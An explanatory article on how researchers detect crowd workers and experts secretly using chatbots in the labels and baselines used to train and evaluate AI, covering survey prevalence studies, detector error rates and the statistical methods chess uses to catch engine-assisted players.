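# Detecting Hidden AI Help in the Human Labels, Baselines and Expert Judgments Used in AI Alignment

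## Unaided human work in alignment, and the ways AI help enters it

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train the models on human judgments of what a good answer looks like and compare the finished models with what people can do. Both practices assume that the people worked without AI. Hidden AI help is the use of an AI system in work that someone presents as a person's own, or that the recipient assumes is unaided. For example, a worker paid to compare two chatbot answers may paste both into another chatbot and submit its verdict. The developer then trains on that verdict, believing it to be a person's judgment.

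Crowd workers secretly use AI often enough to worry the researchers who hire them. Investigators look for signs of AI help in the answers and in records of how people produced them. Some of their statistical methods come from chess, where organisers have long had to distinguish strong players from those who secretly consult a computer.

### Labels, baselines and expert judgments

Training uses labels and demonstrations. A label is a person's answer, such as "toxic" or "response A is better", to a fixed-choice question about an item. A demonstration is a full reply that a person writes for the model to imitate.

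Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI turned both into a working assistant, InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, and the team trained an existing language model, GPT-3, to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. Each ranking splits into pairs, so nine responses yield 36 preference labels, each recording which of two responses a person prefers. On these pairs the team trained a reward model, which takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number, r. Training adjusts the numbers until the gap between them matches the odds that a labeler prefers one response to the other:

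P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A gap of 0 means an even chance, and a gap of 1 means about 73%. In the last step, the language model wrote responses to more prompts and the reward model scored them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then shifted the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. If the reward model has picked up a chatbot's habits from copied labels, it applies them in this step to responses that no person has compared or labelled.

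The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Since honest people differ on more than a quarter of such comparisons, disagreeing with colleagues is not suspicious in itself.

AI models now openly do much of this work. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that is still being updated, reports that model-written replies have largely displaced human demonstrations. For preference labels, however, the leading companies still treat human data as a competitive advantage. A human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while one from a model costs less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. A company that buys human labels therefore pays at least a hundred times the price of AI labels for lower bias, which it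 doesn't get if the labeler copies the label from a model.

To evaluate an AI system, developers can compare its performance on a task with a human baseline, which is the measured performance of people on that task. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) says the people should get the same instructions, answer format and external tools as the AI. Controlled trials of AI assistance need a similar group, called the control arm, whose members are meant to work without AI so that the trial can measure what AI adds.

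What counts as "unaided" depends on each study's rules. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of language models' cognitive abilities, took its baseline from 36 students and engineers, who could use calculators and translation software but not chatbots or search engines. *ChatBench* (2025), which compares people working alone with people using a chatbot, had participants tick a box promising not to use external tools. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, calls for developers to state what resources the human participants had. The concern is that participants who lacked time, tools or motivation would set the baseline too low, making a model look more dangerous than it is. Hidden help from a capable model would instead raise the baseline.

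The remaining kind of human work is expert judgment. Specialists review papers, forecast events and write answer keys, which fix what counts as correct on a test. They may also write rubrics, which list the criteria for grading answers to one prompt. (Lambert's example, for a request to suggest museum exhibits, requires exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period.) Developers often openly have a model write the rubrics, so the question of hidden help arises only where someone has asked for an expert's own criteria. Expert work is also scarce. A crowd project may collect five labels on every item, while an answer key may rest on one specialist, which leaves an investigator no other answers to compare it with.

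### Degrees of help

Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, describe AI use by study participants as a continuum without clear cutoffs. At the light end, a participant uses AI to translate the instructions or smooth the wording of an answer, often innocently. Further along, participants ask a chatbot for a second opinion, edit a draft it wrote, or copy its answer outright. At the far end, an AI agent operates the browser, clicks through the consent form and fills in the questionnaire, handing control back to the person only when it meets a barrier such as a CAPTCHA.

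For prose, the damage arguably grows with the extent of the AI's changes. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) grades changes from spelling correction up to restructuring, on the ground that fixing a spelling error does not normally alter the content. However, language models do not reliably keep to light edits. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 86 student essays on self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT. Even when asked to fix only the grammar, the models changed the meaning, and they shifted it in a common direction across the essays. One student had written that the perks of such cars did not outweigh the cons, and the grammar edit changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

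The same team also ran an experiment in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, 55 of them with access to a chatbot. Heavy users took a neutral position about 69% more often than the group without AI. People who used the chatbot only for information or advice wrote essays that resembled unaided work. This is only partly reassuring about second opinions, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and the light users may have been people with firm views.

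A second opinion from an AI has a much larger effect on labels. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) asked crowd workers to tag excerpts from community conversations with themes such as "mistrust or skepticism", and showed some of them tags suggested by GPT-4. Without suggestions, the majority vote of five workers included 40% of the tags that GPT-4 had chosen. With suggestions, it included 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. The workers could reject every suggested tag, and seeing the suggestions did not make them faster. GPT-4's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.47 when graded against the unaided workers' labels and 0.79 against the labels of those who had seen its suggestions. The effect is probably larger than it was for the essays because a suggested label is already a complete answer, while someone who gets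 a chatbot's advice on an essay still has to write it.

How much AI help matters depends on what the human answer is for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, separates three roles for annotators, who may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence, or hold some authority of their own as representatives of the public. An annotator who applies company policy to new cases is extending the designers' judgment, and AI help does little harm there if it leads to the answer the designers would have given. AI help can even improve evidence about facts. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared ways of labelling preferences against an existing set of human labels. On objective questions, people working with a language model matched that set 87% of the time and people without one 81%. On subjective questions the model made little difference,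 with figures of 77% and 76%.

An answer key in chemistry may therefore survive copying that would ruin a record of taste, because a copied answer can still be correct. The exception is a key that repeats a model's mistakes and is then used to grade that model or a closely related one, because it marks those mistakes as correct. Copying ruins a survey of what people find offensive because a chatbot's answer is not a member of the public's view, even when the two coincide. On Coyne's authority model, a copied answer loses all its value, since an answer counts because of who gave it. Human baselines measure what people can do without help beyond the study's rules, so any such help spoils them, and good help spoils them most.

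Researchers who collect written answers from crowds make similar distinctions. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed such researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Of the 120 who gave a view on acceptable use, about half could accept AI help in some situations, most often for polishing grammar, and 12% ruled it out altogether.

### Disclosed help and ordinary carelessness

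When AI help is disclosed, people who use the data can take it into account. *Alexandria* (2026), a collection of translations into Arabic dialects, allowed AI as an aid to comprehension and vocabulary, and 86% of the 28 participants surveyed had used an AI system or translation tool. Readers can still miss a disclosure, however. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a "human baseline" whose participants could use AI tools as long as they did not rely on them exclusively. The paper states this plainly in its description of the method, but a reader who sees only the baseline figure may well assume the work was unaided.

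Bad human data also existed long before chatbots. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent annotators from human feedback data and found that the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators failed to notice when researchers swapped their stated preferences. Neither problem requires AI, so a detector that flags every unreliable worker as AI-aided will misclassify many people who were only tired or indifferent.

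Workers who copy the same chatbot make the same mistakes, so a majority vote removes fewer errors than it would if the workers were merely careless. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) treats a chatbot's answer as a "cheap signal", one that takes little effort to obtain and that many workers can share. Suppose five workers label an item yes or no, and each is wrong 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 16% of the time. If all five copy one model that is wrong 30% of the time, the majority is also wrong 30% of the time, and adding more workers who copy it doesn't lower that rate. (Real careless errors are not fully independent, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that human inconsistency also leans in particular directions.) The usual quality checks make the problem worse because they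 reward agreement, which a project manager would normally read as a sign of careful work. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, the share of GPT-4's tags that all five workers chose rose from 8% without suggestions to 38% when the screen highlighted them in advance.

### How to score a detector

Four terms describe how well a test for AI help performs. Imagine 100 workers, 20 of whom copied from a chatbot, and a test that flags 19 people:

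| | Aided | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 4 | 19 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 76 | 81 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all workers who are aided, here 20%. The detection rate is the share of aided workers whom the test flags, 15 of 20 or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of honest workers whom it flags, 4 of 80 or 5%. This rate is easy to confuse with the share of flagged workers who are honest, which is 4 of 19, or 21%. That share depends on the base rate. If only 5 workers in 100 were aided, the same test would flag more honest workers than aided ones.

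Most tests produce a score, and the investigator decides how high it must be before a worker is flagged. A lower threshold flags more aided workers and more honest ones. The AUC summarizes the test across all thresholds as the chance that a randomly chosen aided worker gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A high AUC does not guarantee that the test catches many aided workers at the very low false positive rate needed for an accusation.

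### Three questions for a detector

An investigator may want to know how much of a dataset is aided, whether a particular answer is, or whether a particular person cheated.

The question about the dataset is usually the easiest to answer, because it doesn't require identifying anyone and known error rates can be corrected for. If the flagged share is f, the detection rate d and the false positive rate p, then the base rate is (f − p) / (d − p). In the table that gives (0.19 − 0.05) / (0.75 − 0.05), or 20%, which is correct even though the test misjudged nine people. However, d and p have to be accurate for these workers on this task. If the true false positive rate had been 10%, the same 19 flags would give a base rate of about 14%.

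A single answer may provide almost no evidence of AI help. Zhang and colleagues point out that methods that look for an AI writing style can't be used on a multiple-choice label. The investigator can only compare the worker's answer with that of a chosen AI model, called the reference model. Suppose honest workers agree with the reference model 75% of the time (their honest match rate) and copiers always do. One match then raises the probability of copying from 20% to 25%. A written critique of several paragraphs provides much more evidence, since two people rarely choose the same words.

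An investigator judging a person can pool many of their answers. On the same assumptions, and if the items are independent, twenty matches out of twenty raise the probability of AI use from 20% to about 99%. But the result depends on how often that person would match the model unaided. For a skilled worker who would do so 90% of the time, the same twenty matches raise the probability only to about 67%. Someone who copies only the hard items leaves even weaker evidence. Whether a worker cheated also depends on the project's rules, and one who ran the instructions through a translator may have had AI help without breaking any. An estimate for a whole dataset can tolerate some mistakes about individuals, but if the project withholds pay from everyone in the table's flagged row, four people who worked honestly will not be paid.

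## How common hidden AI help is in crowd work

Researchers can estimate how many crowd workers use AI, without accusing any of them, by applying the correction from the example of the 100 workers to the share of answers that a detector flags. Aided answers add true share × detection rate to the flagged share, and honest ones add (1 − true share) × false positive rate, so:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

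Suppose a detector flags 33% of the answers. If its false positive rate is 3% and its detection rate is 90%, the true share of AI-assisted answers is 0.30 / 0.87, or 34%. The correction is small because the false alarms nearly offset the misses. If the rates are instead 10% and 60%, the true share is 0.23 / 0.50, or 46%. A weak detector also magnifies sampling error, since the formula divides by the difference between the two rates. In a sample of 168 workers, the flagged share has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. After correction, the margin is about 8 points with the better detector and 14 with the weaker one.

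The false positive rate is easier to measure than the detection rate, because anything workers wrote before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 is almost certainly their own. Measuring the detection rate requires real examples of hidden AI help, which the people hiding it don't provide. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) tried to produce some by having 88 student volunteers fill in a survey, some with a chatbot and some without. Some students pasted in replies several paragraphs long, which were easy to spot, and none browsed other websites during the survey, though online participants often do. Xu and Malkin concluded that the controlled setting differed too much from real crowd work. Most teams generate the AI text themselves and assume that it resembles what workers submit.

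Even when the detection rate is unknown, the formula gives a minimum for the true share of aided answers. A detector can catch at most 100% of them, so the true share is at least (flagged share − false positive rate) / (1 − false positive rate).

### Two platforms in 2023

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West made an early estimate in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Around 1 June 2023, they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, a dollar each to summarize the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words. The task came from a 2019 experiment, so the team already had human summaries of the same abstracts. They generated 320 more with ChatGPT and trained a classifier to tell the human summaries from the ChatGPT ones. It classified 99% of the test summaries correctly.

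The team then ran the detector on 46 new summaries by 44 workers. It gave 21 of them (46%) at least a 50% probability of being AI-written, and 15 of them (33%) at least a 98% probability. The headline range of 33–46% therefore reflects the choice of threshold. Sampling uncertainty was larger, as the 95% confidence intervals for the two estimates together span 20% to 61%.

Records of pasting gave some support to the classifier. Workers typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier flagged none of these at the stricter threshold. This is weak evidence, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 20% of honest summaries would still flag none of the five about a third of the time. For another 13 summaries, workers pasted text that overlapped very little with the abstract. The classifier flagged 10 of these, which is better evidence and suggests that the pasted text came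 from a chatbot.

A month later a larger team repeated the task with 168 workers on Prolific, a platform aimed at academic researchers, and gave them no instructions about AI. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) gives three estimates of the share of summaries written with AI help, all based on the classifier's output. Counting the summaries with an AI probability above 50% gave 33.3%. Averaging the probabilities, after adjusting them to fit the classifier's actual accuracy, gave 35.2%. Correcting the count for false positives and misses gave 35.4%.

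The three results agree closely, but they all depend on the same classifier, and the error rates used in the correction were measured on unedited ChatGPT summaries. If workers had edited their AI-generated summaries enough that the classifier detected only 60% of them, with no false positives, the same count would mean that more than half of the workers had used AI.

The copy-pasting check was more independent because the classifier had no access to the copy-paste records. The classifier flagged 55% of the summaries whose writers had copied text and 9% of the others. Some of that 9% may have been retyped from a chatbot's answer. If all of the 9% were false positives, and the same rate applied to every writer, the corrected estimate would drop to about 28%. GPTZero, a commercial detector, flagged 28.5% of the same summaries, although in the Mechanical Turk study it had recognised only six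 of ten known ChatGPT summaries. About a third is a reasonable estimate for this task in mid-2023, though the true figure could be further above that than below it.

### Requests, obstacles and admissions

The same team then tested whether they could reduce AI use. On 23 July 2023 they randomly divided 720 Prolific workers among nine versions of the task, which combined three kinds of request with three kinds of obstacle. The indirect request asked for a summary "in your own words". The direct one told workers not to use ChatGPT or other AI models and warned that the researchers would be monitoring. The obstacles were to show the abstract as an image, so that nobody could copy its text, or to disable copy and paste altogether. The classifier gave these estimates of AI use:

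| | No obstacle | Abstract as image | Copy-paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with either obstacle reduced estimated use from 27.6% to about 16%. The direct request alone reduced it only to 24.0%, and the indirect request had no effect distinguishable from chance. False alarms probably raise every estimate by a similar amount, so the real proportional drop may be somewhat larger than the table suggests. The image obstacle is surely less effective now, because workers can give a chatbot a screenshot.

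Afterwards the team asked all the workers whether they had used AI, promising that the answer would not affect their pay or their accounts. They compared the replies with the results of two simple rules designed to produce few false positives. One flagged workers whose text contained four blank lines that ChatGPT's website added when text was copied in a certain way. The other flagged workers who finished faster than someone reading 400 words a minute and typing 80 could have. The rules flagged 31 people, of whom only 11 admitted using AI. Another 31 workers admitted it although the rules had missed them, so each method missed most of the people the other found.

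Forbidding AI may also change what people admit. Among workers who faced no obstacle, the direct request lowered the share who admitted AI use from 15.8% to 3.0%, while the classifier's estimate fell only from 27.6% to 24.0%. These figures are noisy because each group had about 80 people, and among workers who could not paste, admissions were higher with the direct request. Still, a project that bans AI and then asks workers whether they complied will probably undercount AI use.

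### Sameness and lost keywords

Veselovsky and colleagues measured how much wording the summaries of each abstract shared, and found 45.6% overlap among those the classifier flagged and 27.1% among the rest. Part of this gap comes from the method, because a classifier trained on typical ChatGPT summaries selects summaries that resemble them and therefore resemble one another.

Xu and Malkin avoided this problem by identifying suspected AI users mainly from their copying and pasting. The suspected AI answers to a question about drones and privacy had an average similarity in meaning of 0.535 with one another, compared with 0.347 for the other answers. But about nine in ten of the suspected users came from Mechanical Turk, where many participants had closely related internet addresses, so some of the similarity may come from people working together or from one person with several accounts.

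AI help did not make the summaries worse by the usual standards. Veselovsky and colleagues marked the terms in each abstract that described the study's participants, treatment and outcomes, and checked how many the summaries kept. Flagged summaries kept 40.1% of these keywords and the others 31.2%. The gap was similar when the team relied on workers' own admissions of AI use instead. A manager who graded the summaries for completeness would therefore have preferred those from AI users, and might have assigned those workers more tasks.

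Telling workers not to use AI lowered keyword retention by about 6%. The drop also appeared among summaries the classifier labeled as human-written, so the loss of better, AI-written summaries doesn't fully explain it. In the 2025 journal version of the paper, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and their coauthors suggest that workers told to avoid AI became reluctant to reuse phrases from the abstract. Reusing those phrases raises keyword retention, so the summaries' usefulness may have fallen less than their scores. Similarly, a company that bans AI when collecting human demonstrations can get more varied text that scores worse on its own quality checks.

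### Estimates since 2023

In an often-cited survey, 34% of participants on Prolific said they had used AI to help answer open-ended questions. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, by Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero, reported the survey in 2025, though the data are older. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) says the researchers asked about 800 people and promised that admitting AI use would not affect eligibility for future studies. About two-thirds said they had never used AI in this way, about a quarter said they sometimes did and fewer than 10% said they did so very frequently. The most common reason was needing help expressing their thoughts, and many said they used AI when the instructions were unclear.

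The 34% is the share of people who had ever done this, so the share of AI-aided answers should be much lower. For example, if those people used AI in one survey out of five, about 7% of responses would be aided. But some users may have kept quiet despite the promise. Participants who were new to Prolific, male, Black, Republican or college-educated were more likely to report using AI. Where labels are meant to represent the public, AI help would then replace the views of some groups more than others.

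*Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (Zhang, Katoh and Pei, 2025) compared four surveys from 2021 with three from 2023 and 2024, rather than relying on respondents to admit using AI. Language models judged whether each answer was AI-written. GPT-3.5 flagged an average of 6% of the 2021 answers, which must be false alarms, and 31% of the later ones. GPT-4 flagged 42% and 54%. The paper doesn't report what share of AI-written answers the models catch, so these figures give only a minimum for the share of later answers that were AI-written, which is 26% using GPT-3.5 and 20% using GPT-4.

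Even the minimums depend on the false positive rate being the same across surveys, which it clearly is not. GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged 1% of the answers in one of the 2021 surveys and 14% in another. It flagged 18% in the only later survey from Prolific, which implies a minimum share of 17% at the lower error rate and 5% at the higher one. GPT-4 flagged 32% of the answers to a 2023 survey about energy, which is below its average for answers from before ChatGPT, so the formula gives a negative share. GPT-3.5 flagged 49% of the same answers.

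The team also tried a method with very few false alarms. They had language models answer the survey questions in advance and flagged any participant whose answer closely matched one of the models' answers. At a strict threshold, this flagged 0.2% of the earlier answers and 2% of the later ones. The later figure is consistent with a true share of 2% if the method catches every aided answer, or 29% if it catches only 7% of them. A low false positive rate makes an individual flag more credible, but it is little help in estimating prevalence when nobody knows how many aided answers the detector misses.

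More recently, in July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin ran a five-minute survey on drones and privacy on Prolific and Mechanical Turk, with identical entry requirements. They suspected AI use if a participant copied questions and pasted in outside text, pasted into every open-ended answer, or reported using AI. These criteria flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. The samples were small (the Prolific figure is 4 people out of 50, which is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 19%), but chance can't explain such a large gap.

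The 8% does not show that AI use on Prolific has declined since 2023. Giving an opinion about drones takes much less effort than summarising a medical paper, and a count based on pasting misses people who used AI but rarely pasted. Such counts can also overstate AI use. Rilla and colleagues saw up to 45% of participants copy or paste, which Xu and Malkin treat as an upper bound on AI use because people also copy and paste for ordinary reasons.

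Xu and Malkin asked another 50 Prolific participants not to use AI and suspected none of them of using it, but with such small groups the difference from 8% could easily be chance. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copy and paste instead, but at least 27% of participants still appeared to have used AI, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policy.

### Agents that answer on their own

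The estimates above concern people who consult a chatbot, but in 2026 a separate dispute arose over AI agents that complete whole surveys. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), a study led by Andrew Gordon of Prolific, recruited 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms. Its abstract reports suspected agents in 11–16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and in at most 1% on every other platform. The suspected agents behaved more like scripted bots than like language models.

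*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that between 6% and 41% of participants, depending on the platform, failed its tests for AI agents, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Correcting for those false positives, and assuming the tests catch every agent, gives a range of about 4% to 40%, so the best of the seven platforms still has a higher rate than all but one of Gordon's. The tests may overstate the rates, since a distracted person at home might fail them more often than one sitting in front of a researcher. Gordon's detector may also have missed agents.

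Outsiders cannot easily settle this. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that Prolific funded Gordon's study and built the detector it used, which correctly identified all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. But the AI surveys came from five known systems, and the result does not show how often the detector would catch an agent built to evade it. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that an AI agent could pass standard survey checks, objected that Prolific has not let other researchers examine the detector. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar complaint about Westwood, who withheld the code for his demonstration. Gordon co-wrote the reply, and Rothschild used to advise Prolific.

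The letter usefully distinguishes agents from people who use AI to help with their answers. A platform with almost no agents can still have many participants who paste from a chatbot, and the abstract of Gordon's own study mentions evidence of this, particularly on open-ended or difficult questions. The study's low figures for agents are therefore compatible with the much higher estimates for people who use AI.

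### What researchers notice, and the missing figures for labels

In a survey published in June 2026 by Velutharambath and colleagues, 100 of the 155 participating researchers had collected written answers from crowds, and 44 of those 100 had seen AI-generated responses. The share was 60% among those with more than five years of experience, who have had more chances to see one. The survey doesn't measure what share of workers use AI, because a researcher who found one suspicious answer among thousands counts the same as one who found hundreds. People worried about the problem were also more likely to respond to the survey.

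The survey gives better evidence of how researchers handle suspected AI responses. Of the 44, 57% had excluded such responses from their data, but 14% had kept some without marking them. The most common signs they relied on were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work, and only five had used an automated detector. Of the 100 researchers, 58% had crowd workers evaluate model output and 38% used them to collect training data, both of which are close to alignment work. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted using generative AI to fill in the survey.

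None of these studies measured how often people ask a chatbot which label to choose, and none observed preference labelling inside an AI company. The 2023 experiments used summarising because it is tedious for people and easy for AI, so their results are a poor guide to tasks that take one click. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026), a review of the evidence, also rates the risk as highest for text-heavy tasks.

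Xu and Malkin provide the only hint about AI use on fixed-choice questions. Their survey included a multiple-choice question to check that participants had understood a paragraph. Three leading chatbots all answered it correctly, but only 67% of suspected AI users did, compared with 91% of everyone else. Many suspected AI users seem to have used AI for the written answers and clicked through the rest on their own. But most of these suspected users came from Mechanical Turk, so their low score may reflect careless work there more than the behavior of AI users elsewhere.

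Hidden AI use could be more or less common in preference labelling than in surveys. Comparing two long, technical responses is hard, and a chatbot can do it in seconds. Random clicking is even faster, but it fails quality checks that reward agreement, which a chatbot's choices often pass. But companies may screen and monitor their contractors more closely than survey platforms do, which would discourage AI use.

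The missing figure matters a lot for majority votes. If 35% of labelers copied the same chatbot and a project randomly assigned five labelers to each item, the copiers would be the majority on about 24% of items. If 8% copied, they would be the majority on about 0.5%.

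## How chess detects engine help from the moves alone

A chess move, like a label, is a choice from a fixed list of options and has no writing style to examine. Organisers sometimes suspect a player of secretly consulting an engine, a program that evaluates positions and recommends moves. They can search the player for a phone during the event, but afterwards the moves may be the only evidence. A statistical test developed for such cases uses only the moves, comparing how often the player chose the engine's preferred move with how often an honest player of the same strength would have chosen it in the same positions.

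Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and an International Master at chess, designed the test. FIDE, the international chess federation, approves only this method in its *Fair Play Regulations* (2024). The test measures strength by Elo rating, a number calculated from a player's past results. A good club player is rated about 1600, a master 2200 and a contender for the world championship 2800. Someone rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 75% of the points in their games.

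### Why a fixed cut-off fails

*Statistics and Analytics in Chess* (Regan, 2013) shows why a simpler rule, such as punishing anyone who matches the engine's first choice more than 70% of the time, doesn't work. Honest match rates rise with skill, from about 46% for players rated 2000 to 58% for those rated 2800, and depend heavily on the positions a player faces. Anatoly Karpov and Mikhail Tal tied for first at a 1979 tournament in Montreal, yet Tal had the highest match rate in the field, 61.6%, and Karpov the lowest, 49.9%. Regan's model, which takes the positions into account, gives 56.8% for Tal and 51.0% for Karpov. In 2012 the grandmaster Le Quang Liem matched the engine on 69.1% of his moves at a tournament where he scored only three and a half points out of nine.

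People still cite raw figures in public accusations. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik has questioned other players' results, citing winning streaks, game accuracy and performance ratings. According to FIDE's *Case no. 12/2025* (2026), a disciplinary decision about his conduct, three experts, including Regan, objected that accuracy and performance ratings are unreliable for proving misconduct. Kramnik maintained that his evidence was reliable and said he was willing to submit it for independent review.

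### From move values to probabilities

*Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) sets out the original model. An engine gives every plausible move in a position a value, measured in pawns. The gap between the best move and any other move is how much that other move loses. The model then shrinks the gaps in positions where one side is well ahead, because data from more than 150,000 games indicated that people pay less attention to small differences there. A half-pawn slip counts as 0.41 in an equal position, but as only 0.13 for a player who was three pawns ahead.

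Two numbers describe the player's skill. Sensitivity, s, reflects how well the player notices small differences between moves, and a lower value is better. Consistency, c, reflects how reliably the player avoids large mistakes, and a higher value is better. If δ_i is the scaled gap for move i, and p_1 is the probability that the player finds the engine's first choice, then the probability of move i is:

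p_i = p_1^exp((δ_i / s)^c), with all the probabilities adding up to 1

Suppose a position has three legal moves, with (δ_i / s)^c equal to 0, 0.5 and 1. Since exp(0) is 1, exp(0.5) is about 1.65 and exp(1) is about 2.72, the moves have probabilities p_1, p_1^1.65 and p_1^2.72. These add up to 1 only if p_1 is about 0.51, which makes the others about 0.33 and 0.16. An honest player of this skill would therefore match the engine about half the time in this position.

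The formula makes each move's probability a power of the best move's probability, whereas models of consumer choice usually make it a multiple. Regan (2024), in *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess*, reports that using multiples grossly underestimates how often people play the second- and third-best moves, while using powers underestimates it only slightly.

To find s and c for each level of skill, Regan and Haworth collected games in which both players had ratings close to 1600, 1700 and so on up to 2700. For each group they searched for the values that best reproduced the moves people had actually played. After smoothing, the results ran from s = 0.168 and c = 0.436 at 1600 to s = 0.080 and c = 0.513 at 2700. With these values, the formula gives the following probabilities in a position with one best move, one slightly worse move (a scaled gap of 0.05) and one bad move (a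 gap of 0.30):

| | Rated 1600 | Rated 2700 |
|---|---|---|
| Best move | 55% | 62% |
| Slightly worse move | 34% | 35% |
| Bad move | 11% | 3% |

The stronger player finds the best move only a little more often but plays the bad one much less often. Across whole games, the fitted model gave match rates of 44.0% for players rated 1600 and 56.2% for players rated 2700, close to the actual rates of 42.9% and 56.3%.

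The model is less accurate for single positions than for totals. It contains no knowledge of chess beyond the engine's values, and the original version always gives the engine's first choice the highest probability, so it can't predict that people will fall into a trap. Regan's blog post *Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* (2017) describes an attempt to fix this by adding a parameter for moves whose flaws an engine finds only when it searches deeply. The totals then fitted much better, but some individual probabilities became absurd. In one well-known opening position, 94 of 911 players (10%) had chosen the engine's third-ranked move. The original model gave that move a probability of 7.5%, and the expanded one gave it almost zero.

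Regan compares the expanded model to a box of stopped watches. If an official hands them out at random to runners, the times on the watches may match the overall spread of the runners' times, although no watch has timed a runner. The current version of the model keeps the extra parameter but tightly limits it.

### From probabilities to a z-score

Adding up the probability of a match on each move gives the number of matches to expect from honest play. The same probabilities also determine how much that number varies by chance, using a formula given by Regan, Macieja and Haworth, in *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*. If p is the probability of a match on a given move and the moves are independent, the standard deviation is √Σp(1 − p). The z-score is the surplus of matches divided by this standard deviation:

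z = (observed matches − expected matches) / √Σp(1 − p)

For example, if a player makes 200 moves and has a 0.55 probability of matching the engine's choice on each without help, the expected number of matches is 110 and the standard deviation is about 7. A player who matches 130 times has a z-score of about 2.8. But moves within a game are not fully independent, since a player may follow one plan for several moves in a row. Regan (2022), in *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, lowers z-scores by 10–15% to correct for this, which leaves this player at about 2.5. Honest players score 2.5 or more about one time in 161.

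In real games, p varies widely from move to move. Recapturing a piece may have a match probability of 0.95, so playing it adds only 0.05 to the surplus. Matching the engine on a difficult move, where p is 0.2, adds 0.8. A long run of obvious moves can therefore produce a high match rate without raising the z-score much.

The full test uses two further measures. In about 8–10% of positions, several moves tie for best, so one measure counts any of them as a match. The other is the average scaled gap in value between the player's moves and the best ones. This second measure should help when a cheat used a different engine from the investigator's, because the two engines may rank different moves first even when those moves are almost equally good. Under FIDE's regulations, the three z-scores are combined into one.

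Regan also had to check that honest players get the scores the bell curve predicts. *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation* (Regan, 2024) describes millions of randomised trials on "Frankenstein Players", artificial players assembled from real games. The trials focused on sets of 4, 9 and 16 games, roughly the range from a weekend event to a long match, and Regan used them to set the correction for dependent moves. They are a reasonable check on false accusations if the people in the training games played honestly, but they can't show how many cheats the test misses. Regan calls avoiding false accusations "safety" and catching cheats "sensitivity", and he has accepted some loss of sensitivity to keep the model robust and its results explainable.

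### Screening and the full test

The full test takes hours of computing per game, so organisers begin with a faster screening test. It compares a player's match rate and average error with the usual figures for the player's rating, and ignores how difficult the positions were. According to the University at Buffalo lecture notes *CSE702 Week 4A*, the test converts each figure to a z-score, combines the two into a single z-score, z, and gives a screening score of 50 + 5z.

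The expected score is therefore 50 and the standard deviation is 5, as for the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin. Scores from 40 to 60 count as normal, and Regan treats 65 as an amber alert, 70 as orange and 75 as red. By chance alone, a score of 65 or more occurs about once in 750 performances, and 70 or more about once in 30,000. Regan (2025) explains in *Prof. Regan’s statistical system*, an article for tournament officials, that he used the coin scale partly to remind people that screening is only a first stage. In 2023 a player rated in the 1400s had a screening score of 75 but earned only four points out of nine.

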